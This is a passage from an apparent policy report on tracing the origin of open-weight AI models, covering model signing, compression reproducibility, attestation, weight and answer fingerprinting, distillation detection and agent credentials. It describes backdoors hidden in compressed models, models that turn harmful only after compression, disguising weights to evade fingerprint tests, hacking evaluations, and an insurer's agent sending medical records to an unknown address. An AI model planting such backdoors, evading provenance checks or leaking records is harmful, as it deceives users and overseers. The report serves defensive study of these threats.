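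The study's simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned against assuming that open-weight models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

A test of the next strong open-weight model supported this warning. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by the 27th. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested how well it could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. They reported that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program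 on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes inferred from this that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

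They called these results preliminary, and K3's overall score rests on a single set of tasks. The test also came only three months after the April advances, too soon to tell whether the gap had widened permanently. In one respect, the comparison overstates the gap a criminal would find, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public cannot do, whereas K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

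Broader measures put the average lag at about four months. One of Mozilla's estimates uses data from the evaluation group METR, which rates models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Mozilla calculated that open-weight models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight models can.

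| Measure | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated network, GLM-5.2 only (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of general capability (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4 months on average |
| Length of task, from METR's data (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AI World's combined ranking (凤凰网) | December 2026 | 2 to 5 months |

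These averages hide large differences between skills. The November survey reports that K3 and the newer GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, one percentage point less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the other open-weight models under 10%. A regulator worried about biological weapons could therefore infer little from a four-month lag in programming.

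Four to seven months is short by the standards of the web's trust system. Google took 22 months to publish its plan for distrusting Symantec. If an AI developer found a dangerous ability in a hosted model and a gatekeeper took that long to respond, people could by then have spent over a year downloading open-weight models with the same ability.

### Many operators, few developers

Access to near-frontier models has spread widely. Anyone can download them, and customers can rent many of them from companies that did not develop them. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro without using their developers' services. Individuals who run models on their own hardware are further behind. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below.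 The largest open-weight model of early 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each.

The ability to create such models has spread much less. Most American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, lists the main exceptions from the August survey, which all came from Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab or Arcee AI. The Chinese developers in the survey include Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Tencent. Even some of these had few users at the beginning of 2026, when Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Qwen, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek, dominated adoption.

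A trust system could therefore get signatures on most of the important original models by persuading perhaps twenty companies, which is about as manageable as dealing with the web's certificate authorities. The comparison fails for derivative models, because they need nothing from the original developer, whereas websites have to keep going back to a certificate authority. The original developer may never learn that a derivative exists.

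Because there are so few original developers, a government could quickly change the supply of new models. TNW reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Such limits could slow the spread of later models, but people abroad would keep the copies they already have.

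## Systems that already sign and log AI models

The companies that make most of the important models could start signing them now, because the software is free and a few of these companies already use it. The best-known system is Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a public log of software signatures and has extended its tools to AI models. Its designers borrowed heavily from Certificate Transparency (CT).

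### Signing a model with Sigstore

To sign a model made up of several weight files, some settings and a table for splitting text into tokens, the signing program hashes every file and lists the hashes in a document called a manifest. A single signature on the manifest covers the whole model. The program splits very large files into one-gigabyte pieces so that it can hash several at once.

The developer next logs in with an ordinary account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and the account provider issues a token that confirms who has logged in. Meanwhile, the program creates a new key pair. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the developer's login identity, such as an email address. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.

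The program needs the private key only to sign the manifest, so there is no long-term key to steal. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's append-only log, which returns an inclusion proof. The developer publishes all this evidence in a small file next to the model.

Anyone who downloads the model can run the same program to hash the files again and check the signature, the certificate and the proof. The check still works years later, because the log shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. On the web, an expired certificate stops working. In Sigstore, expiry only limits how long a key can sign, so a signature stays valid indefinitely, even if the model is dangerous.

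The user also has to tell the program whose signature to expect, such as granite.preview@ibm.com for IBM's Granite models. A browser takes the expected name from the address bar, but someone downloading a model has to find the right identity somewhere else.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed hashing, signing and logging models on a powerful server. Llama-3.1-8B (30 gigabytes) took 1.5 seconds, and Llama-3.1-405B (2.3 terabytes) took 32 minutes. Signing and logging took about half a second of that time, and hashing took the rest. Checking a signature took only 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing.

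### Attacks that signing detects and misses

| What went wrong | Does the user's check fail? | Who could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| A hub or an intruder changed a file after signing | Yes | The user |
| The publisher gave one customer a special version | No, if the publisher logged it | Anyone who compares the log entries |
| A thief signed a model through the publisher's account | No | The publisher, if it watches the log |
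| A stranger signed a model under a similar name | Only if the user entered the right identity | The user, or the imitated publisher |
| Someone tampered with the model before signing | No | Perhaps the publisher's own staff |
| The publisher signed a harmful model | No | Whoever tests the model |

The log matters most when someone steals a publisher's account. The thief's certificate and signature would be genuine, but he could not use them without leaving a log entry that the publisher can find. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a similar case, in which a rogue employee releases a model in the company's name. As on the web, this protection depends on somebody reading the log.

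Tampering before signing is a real danger. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for interfering with a model's training. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and adding another signature at publication. Signing early would give an insider less time to alter the model unnoticed.

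A user who checks a model's signature can trust that the file is the publisher's, but the publisher may have trained the model badly or with bad intentions. Meiklejohn and colleagues, several of whom helped to build the system, write that a user can't learn from a signature alone what a model does or how it was produced. Some claims for signing go too far, such as Google's (2025) statement that if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, signing a model and checking it at every step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model".

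CoSAI also suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". At most, this is true when someone else's changes to the file caused the failure. If the file did the damage as signed, the signature is evidence against the producer.

### Who signs models today

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for model signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that publishers can sign with Sigstore, a company certificate, a certificate they issued to themselves or a plain key. This choice makes the standard easy to adopt, but a publisher that uses its own key can skip Sigstore's public log.

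NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how users check the signature against NVIDIA's own certificate, without a public log. The instructions include downloading that certificate from the catalogue's own servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers could give new customers a false model and a matching false certificate. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but customers would need a signature from Meta to check that it matches Meta's release.

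Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, tested a way to sign models that requires no extra work from authors. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors uploaded their models as usual, while Kaggle vouched for their identity to Sigstore, signed the models during the upload and recorded each signature in Sigstore's log. But a thief who broke into an author's account would presumably get his own files signed automatically. Users would also have to trust Kaggle not to sign in an author's name without permission, though the author could find such a signature in the log.

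Hugging Face, the largest model hub, leaves signing to its users. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models there, but IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. Anyone checking a signature has to install a separate program and run a command.

The hub's own signing option is older and covers commits, which are saved changes to a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, an author must create a long-lived key, upload the public half to the hub and set up their software to use it. The hub then marks the author's commits as "Verified". In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user complained that the hub did not publish some authors' keys, so a check on the user's own computer could give a different result from the hub's label. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the hub's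 models used commit signing.

In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced that automated systems could publish models to the hub by proving their identity for each job, without a stored password. This leaves fewer access keys that could leak. The feature controls who can upload a file, but it does not give the person who downloads it a signature to check.

Python's package index, PyPI, used to offer optional signatures based on PGP, an older technology in which each author manages a long-lived key. Hugging Face's commit signing works in much the same way. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that few PyPI authors signed anything and that nobody could verify a significant portion of the signatures. PyPI's maintainers removed the feature in 2023.

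Sigstore does away with long-lived keys, which should prevent many of the unverifiable signatures, but it may not do much about the lack of interest. Maven Central, a large collection of Java packages, gets signatures by requiring them for publication, and a model hub could do the same. Sigstore's developers hope to build signing into popular AI software such as PyTorch, so that saving a model would also sign it. Neither measure would make users check signatures, so the programs that load models would have to check them by default, as browsers do with certificates, and refuse any model that failed.

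### What happens when someone compresses a signed model

Suppose a company signs an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, too much for many laptops, so a hobbyist quantizes them, which compresses them to about 5 gigabytes. Quantization divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number that roughly gives the original weight when multiplied by the scale. The compressed file has a different hash, so the company's signature doesn't apply to it.

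Under CoSAI's approach, the hobbyist must sign the new file and link it to the model he started from. His signature would show who had compressed the model. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that he could just as easily sign a file with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that he can trigger later. The company's signature would not reveal the backdoor, because it covers only the original model. To confirm the link, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

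For most compressed models, nobody has the information to do this. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with compressed models in the GGUF format, and could assess 198. None of those recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild. The original weights and other inputs were in principle available for 148, but no repository fully described the software environment used for compression, and only 19 named the version of the compression program.

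This information matters because two honest people can get different files. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others also round after the multiplication. The difference is tiny, but it can make the program choose a different scale for a block and therefore store different numbers.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. Using only the published descriptions, they rebuilt one. After adding the correct rounding setting and a list of how precisely the publisher had stored each part of the model, they could rebuild seven files exactly on a standard PC processor, but only five on an Apple computer with a different type of chip. The eighth file came from an older version of the program, and they never found the settings that had produced it.

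Many publishers also use a file of statistics showing which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recalculated one of these files from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 parts. A publisher therefore has to release the original statistics as well.

If small differences are accepted as rounding errors, attackers could hide changes among them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small, randomly placed changes could have passed as rounding errors. A targeted attack needed far fewer. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers for a single word, and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

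One recommendation is to rebuild compressed models exactly, as software developers already do with programs. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical when rebuilt in its continuous tests. Whoever compresses a model would sign a list of every input and setting. Independent volunteers would repeat the compression and publish signed results in an append-only log, so ordinary users would only need to look up the results. One compiler setting removes most of the rounding differences between rebuilds with no measurable loss of quality, but as of September 2026 llama.cpp, a widely used compression program, did not use it by default.

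A successful rebuild proves only that nobody tampered with the model during compression. An attacker can prepare an original model that behaves normally until someone compresses it, and a rebuild would then reproduce the harmful version exactly. The original publisher's signature would at least show who published the original model.

Compression is also the easy case, because repeating it takes little computing power. If the hobbyist had trained the model further on his own data, volunteers would need that data and far more computing power to repeat the training. If a derivative's maker signs nothing, investigators have to look for traces of the original in the model itself, which the next section covers.

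### Recording how a model was made

Outsiders can rarely repeat a model's training, so some researchers want to record it as it happens. The main problem is finding a witness that the developer cannot corrupt.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) relies on the processor for evidence of how a model was made. Each stage of the work runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip designed to prevent the computer's owner from inspecting or altering it. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running inside. Atlas hashes all of a stage's inputs and outputs, signs the record with a key created inside the protected area, and adds it to a modified version of Rekor. Each record includes the hash of the previous stage's record, so an investigator can trace the finished model back to its data.

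In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. The tests covered only further training of language models that are small by current standards, and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that supporting attestation on graphics processors, which do most of the computation for large models, was still difficult. Atlas also assumes that the chip has no known flaws, that nobody attacks it physically and that the log's operator is honest, an assumption CT's designers tried hard to avoid.

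*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware by having the training service record and sign how each model was made. Customers upload a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but cannot run their own code. The service trains the model by an approved procedure, hashes all the files and signs a list of what it used, called an AI bill of materials. Producing this list took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

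The prototype's simplicity limits it to a few standard tasks in one software framework, so a company developing a new kind of model couldn't use it. Everyone also has to trust the service, which signs all its records with a single key. Vandendriessche and colleagues left a public log to future work, so a dishonest operator could replace an old record with a new one, and outsiders would have no public copy to check it against. Both AIBoMGen and Atlas can record exactly which dataset a developer used, but neither can detect whether somebody had poisoned the data beforehand.

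Many developers refuse to publish their training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way for a developer to prove whether a single item is in the data while keeping the rest secret. The developer puts hidden versions of all the items into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A secret key assigns every possible item a fixed position in the tree. If a novelist asks about her book, the developer proves that it calculated the book's position correctly, then shows either that the book is there or that the position is empty.

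Building the tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took only tens of microseconds. But because the tree relies on hashes, a proof of absence covers only the exact text checked, so an edition with one comma changed would count as a different item.

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness. The developer builds the tree, and nothing forces it to include everything it trained on. If it trained on the novel but left it out of the tree, it could still produce a valid proof that the novel was not in the tree. A regulator could inspect the training, or a system like Atlas could build the tree on protected hardware. Cryptographers have also designed ways for a developer to prove, without revealing the data, that it trained a model on a given dataset, but as of 2025 nobody had made them practical for large models.

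### Hosted models and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A signature on a model file is little help to users of a hosted model, because they never receive the file. Spoczynski and colleagues note that a provider could serve a smaller model than the customer paid for. The customer needs evidence of what the provider's computer is currently running, and attestation can supply some of it.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple wanted to show users, without asking them to take its word, that its servers would use their data only to answer their requests and would not store it or let staff read it.

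Before Apple deploys a new version of the server software, it records the software's hashes in a public append-only log. It also promised to publish the software within 90 days so that researchers could look for flaws or hidden functions. When a server starts, a security chip measures the software as it loads. The server can then present a signed attestation containing these measurements and a public encryption key.

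The user's phone checks that the attestation comes from a genuine Apple server and that the measurements match a version in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it. Phones would refuse to send data to a server running software that Apple hadn't logged, and researchers could examine any software that it had.

Apple's system is closer to the web's than anything else in this section, because the phone checks the server as a browser would. This is possible because Apple controls both the phones and the servers. That control is also the weak point, because Apple makes the security chips, certifies them and writes the program that does the checking. Apple tried to compensate by giving researchers tools to run the server software on their own Macs and offering up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

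Apple's design is meant to protect the user's data. To prove which model was answering, a provider would have to extend the attestation to the model's weights. The server would hash the weights as it loaded them and include the hash in its signed statement, and the logged software would have to be unable to run any other weights. The provider could still keep the weights secret, because only their hash would be public. The attestation would also have to cover additional weights, standing instructions and filters, since a provider could use any of these to change the model's answers without changing the main weights.

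A matching hash would be of little use to a customer unless an independent evaluator had tested the same model and logged the results under that hash. The evaluator would also need to test it on an attested server, since otherwise the provider could offer one model for testing and sell another. A hospital could then confirm that the model reading its scans was the one that had passed the test, which it usually has to take on trust at present.

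The largest models are also harder to protect because they run on many graphics processors at once, and each processor and the connections between them would need protection. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, hashing a 2.3-terabyte model would add about half an hour to each server start, although a provider could split the work across several machines.

Finally, the customer's software would have to refuse to connect to servers that could not prove what they were running. Apple could build this into its own phones, but other companies' customers reach hosted models through thousands of programs. A provider with something to hide could decline to offer attestation, and would lose business only if enough of those programs required it.

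## Experiments on recognising a model after it has been changed

Without a signature or an attestation, an investigator has to judge a model's origin from the model itself. A derivative model resembles its parent only to a degree, and unrelated models also resemble one another slightly, so the investigator needs a statistical test rather than the exact match used for a web certificate. The test will sometimes flag an unrelated model (a false match) and sometimes miss a real derivative. The features that such tests compare are called model fingerprints.

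These tests would be useful for many models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face named no parent.

### Comparing weights

A developer starts training by setting a model's weights to random numbers. Training changes the weights a lot, but later fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so the fine-tuned model keeps recognisable traces of the original's weights. Two models that started from different random numbers do not share such traces, even if their developers used the same data.

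*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents an exact test of whether two models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, so the units of two unrelated models should match no better in their original order than in a shuffled one. The test measures the similarity of the two models, then shuffles the units of one model 99 times and measures again each time. If the models are unrelated, the original order has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs line up in order. For related models, the probability of the observed match arising by chance was below 1 in 10^300.

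Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which gave 210 pairs. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs, including those with a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests correctly classed them as unrelated. A match does not show which model came first or whether both descend from a third, so an investigator would need release dates or log entries to establish that.

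Bin Adil and Aamir built a scanner for everyday use. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the 15-gigabyte file for a model with seven billion parameters, always at the same positions, and compares them with stored samples from 37 well-known original models. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. In a trial, the scanner picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings. The trial was small, so an actual false-match rate of almost 3% could have produced the same result.

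The scanner also worked on some compressed files. A copy of a Mistral model in the GGUF format scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, while an unrelated model scored 0.003. The scanner gave no verdict on a copy compressed by another method, and it failed to recognise SOLAR-10.7B as a derivative of Mistral, whose 32-layer model SOLAR's makers had extended to 48 layers.

Merged models were easier than one might expect. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents, so each sampled weight y in the merged model is roughly

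y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1,

where the x's are the parents' weights at the same position. With about half a million samples, the scanner can solve for the proportions. The maker of one merged model, Monarch-7B, had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the scanner recovered 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, however, and a list without the true parents gives misleading proportions.

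### A false accusation in Korea

On 1 January 2026 Seokhyun Ko, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that another Korean company, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The accusation was serious because Upstage was in a government programme that required companies to build their models from scratch. Ko's evidence was that a small set of weights, called LayerNorm parameters, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.

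LayerNorm parameters are mostly positive and close together, so comparing them gives almost any two models a high similarity score. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison after subtracting the average from each list of parameters, which leaves only the pattern of high and low values. The similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. Microsoft's unrelated Phi model had also scored 0.99 against GLM, and fell to 0.02. A model derived from GLM stayed at about 1.0.

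According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage had already answered the charge by disclosing its full training records at a public session on 2 January, broadcast live on YouTube, and Ko apologised the next day.

In an earlier dispute, in July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, compared with a typical 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei's laboratory said it had developed the model independently (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party was able to rerun it.

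### Comparing answers

An investigator who cannot get a model's weights can still test it with prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent the same short, random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parents and a group of unrelated control models. They recorded only the next token each model chose, and measured the similarity of two models as the share of prompts on which their tokens matched.

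Some pairs of original models agreed on as many as 64% of the prompts, so no fixed level of agreement proves that one model was derived from another. The test instead checks whether the suspect model agrees with one possible parent significantly more often than with any other model. The standard is stricter when there are more models to compare.

Across more than 600 small models from Hugging Face, each with at most four billion parameters, the test found 80 to 90% of the derivatives, and 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. Asking more questions found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. For instance, two medical models trained on similar texts may answer alike. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls, picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of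 the reported matches were correct.

### One per cent of 2.96 million

In those experiments, a large share of the models were derivatives. On a model hub, very few models will descend from any particular model an investigator is looking for, so false matches can outnumber true ones even if their rate is low.

Suppose a developer recalls a model that has 1,000 unlabelled derivatives among the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face. A test that finds 90% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other models would flag 900 derivatives and about 29,600 other models. The table shows how many of each would remain after keeping only those that a second or third test also flags, assuming the tests have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently.

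| Tests a model must fail | Innocent models flagged | Derivatives flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 29,600 | 900 | 3% |
| Two | 296 | 810 | 73% |
| Three | 3 | 729 | Over 99% |

Each extra test also misses some real derivatives, and tests are rarely independent. If the second test repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 15,000 unrelated models would still be flagged. Two measures of the same weights may well share mistakes, so it would be better to use one test that compares weights and another that compares answers. Similar training data can make two medical models answer alike, but it does not give them matching weights.

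The problem grows if the investigator has no particular parent in mind. If each comparison has a 1% false-match rate and errors are independent, a model checked against 37 possible parents, all unrelated to it, has a 31% chance of matching at least one.

The other solution is a much stricter threshold, which the exact test on weights allows. If Zhu and colleagues' test flagged only results that would occur by chance once in a billion times, a search of the whole hub would probably produce no false matches. Tests based on answers cannot get close to that error rate, because their false matches come largely from real similarities between models, which a stricter threshold does not remove.

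### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student can pick up much of the teacher's ability without containing any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues' tests therefore classify the two as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation. If a developer recalled a faulty teacher, a search for its weights would not find its students.

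The subject is also politically charged. Fortune (2026) reported that American politicians and companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had accused Chinese developers of illicitly distilling American models, and that Beijing called the claim "groundless".

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the teacher's influence by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each possible teacher and measure how surprising each version finds them, based on the probabilities it gives to the words. The score for a teacher is

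surprise of the earlier version − surprise of the student.

The teacher with the highest score is the most likely source. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 small students distilled for the study, and from ten candidates for seven publicly released students of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

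Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. With the true teacher on the list, the method's confidence was high enough to name it for only 13 of the 19 students. With the true teacher removed, the method should have named none of the candidates. It made no mistakes when the researchers had set the confidence threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it wrongly named another candidate in 5 of 19 cases when the teacher was new to the method.

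*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's text, so an investigator can use it without the earlier version or the word probabilities. The method replaces every word with its part of speech, counts the sequences of three to five parts of speech, and looks for a teacher whose grammatical patterns are unusually close to the student's. The researchers tested it on 12 public models that other people had developed from two students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly by further training without any new DeepSeek answers. It identified DeepSeek-R1 as the original teacher of all 12. Other teachers may be harder to recognise, since the test covered only this one.

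### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also prepare for a dispute by training a model, before release, to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it almost certainly descends from the original.

These planted fingerprints survive a fair amount of ordinary modification. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they still worked after compression, and most models kept them after further training on general instructions or medical conversations. Merging models is a greater threat because it can erase a fingerprint while keeping the model's abilities, according to *EverTracer* (2025). That paper's own method held up well, but some rival fingerprints were completely undetectable after further training.

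Planting secret prompts and answers can't help identify the millions of models already in circulation. A dishonest developer could also find an odd answer in somebody else's model and claim to have planted it. A public log would help against such false claims, because a developer that logged a hash of its prompts and answers before release could later reveal them and prove it had chosen them in advance.

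### Which model is this service running?

Customers of a hosted model usually need to know only whether the service runs the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test this in *Model Equality Testing* by collecting two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. Their test counts how often two answers have the same character in the same position. If answers match more within each set than between the sets, the service is probably running something different.

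In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time (the median across cases), with a 5% false-alarm rate. It nearly always detected when a different model had replaced the original, although the detection rate fell to about 75% for some closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then audited nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They tightened the false-alarm rate to 1%, at which about 0.3 of the 31 services would be flagged by chance, and flagged 11. Every Perplexity service failed, and one was about as far from Meta's original as a different company's model would be. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and says that no audited company saw the results before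 publication.

A failed test does not prove fraud, because the company may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark or got a setting wrong. For models with secret weights, testers can use the official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three unofficial resellers this way and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's. The paper warns that a pass covers only the answers sampled, and the service could change its model the next day.

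### When the operator hides the origin

Most of these success rates come from models whose makers were not trying to hide anything. Nikolić and colleagues treat operators who adapt to the test as out of scope, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that also compares answers, assumes that nobody has altered the model to evade it. The people an investigator most wants to catch may try to evade these tests.

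*FNF* (2026) reports that a model's weights can be disguised without changing its answers, which makes simple comparisons of weights fail. Such a disguise also defeats Zhu and colleagues' exact test, so they designed a second test that first works out which parts of the two models correspond. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after they retrained any one of its 32 main blocks from scratch. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but it gave the expected results on 141 unrelated pairs. Heavy further training can also make a model harder to recognise, even without a disguise. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that such training clearly lowered two established measures of weight similarity for some models, while a newer method's score stayed close to 1.

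Tests for distillation are more fragile. The table shows how often Rawat and colleagues' method identified the right teacher under less favourable conditions. The last two rows come from Jang and colleagues, who compared it with their own method.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher had followed highly customised instructions | 100% | 50% |
| The investigator saw the teacher's final answers but not its reasoning | 100% | 0% |
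| The investigator used the wrong earlier version of the student | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| The prompts were general conversation instead of mathematics | 12 of 12 | 0 or 4 of 12, depending on the prompts |

All of these conditions can arise without an intent to deceive. Many companies already hide their models' reasoning for their own purposes. Jang and colleagues' method identified the correct teacher for all 12 models, even with conversational prompts, but they did not test it against anyone trying to defeat it.

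Every test needs access to either the model's weights or a service that answers queries, and a fraudster who runs a derivative on his own computer gives an investigator neither.

### A lead, a hub's check or proof in court

Any of these tests is good enough for finding leads, because a mistake only wastes some of an investigator's time and does no harm to the suspect. For the insurer's leaking agent, a two-minute scan could suggest which company's model the anonymous user had compressed, even if the user had left the parent blank. The scan could not rule out a backdoor, which might change too few weights to affect the similarity score.

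A hub could compare weights automatically. At two minutes per model, checking Hugging Face's 2,500 new models a day would take four computers, and 100 computers could check the existing 2.96 million in about six weeks. A 1% false-match rate would wrongly flag about 25 new uploads a day, few enough for staff to review. It would be sensible to ask the uploader of a flagged model where it came from. If the hub deleted flagged models automatically, a search for one recalled model could remove thousands of unrelated ones.

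A match in these experiments may not be proof in court. Bin Adil and Aamir describe their results as "Statistical consistency, not proof", and phrase every match as weights being consistent with descent from a given model. Zhu and colleagues' exact test could be strong evidence, because its false-match rate holds however the accused company made its model. But the test depends on how the accuser trained its own model, so a court would have to check that training.

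The court should also not let the accuser choose the test inputs. *SELF* (2025) showed that one published method gave unrelated models a similarity as high as 0.68 on some inputs, and that specially designed inputs could make two independent models look related under another. A neutral expert could fix the method and inputs in advance, run the same test on models known to be unrelated, and ask both companies for their training records. Upstage cleared its name within two days because it had kept such records and was willing to show them.

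Evidence of distillation is still too weak to decide a case by itself. Rawat and colleagues applied their method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B and identified DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher, which was consistent with the release dates. They still called the result a preliminary exploration, partly because real models may have several teachers, which may themselves have learned from one another.

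## Certificates and registries for AI agents that act online

A fraudster can run a derivative model on his own computer without showing it to anyone. But to book flights or open bank accounts, the model has to deal with an airline or a bank, and either can turn it away. Several groups have therefore proposed credentials for agents.

### Why agents resemble websites

Website owners get certificates because browsers would otherwise warn visitors away. An airline could likewise refuse agents without a valid credential, which would give their operators a reason to get one. The airline is a relying party, since it loses money if an agent's claims are false, and it controls something the agent needs. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, see such refusals as a way to improve safety, because restricting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do.

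An online service checks the agent visiting it, whereas a web browser checks the site it visits. Four root programs decide which certificates nearly all browsers accept, but every airline, bank and shop could set its own rules for agents. A company that handles traffic for many websites could check agents for all of them.

An agent's credential protects people only if the service the agent contacts is honest. The insurer's claims-handling agent sent medical records to an unknown address, and whoever ran that address would have accepted them from any sender, with or without a credential.

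### An ID for each running agent

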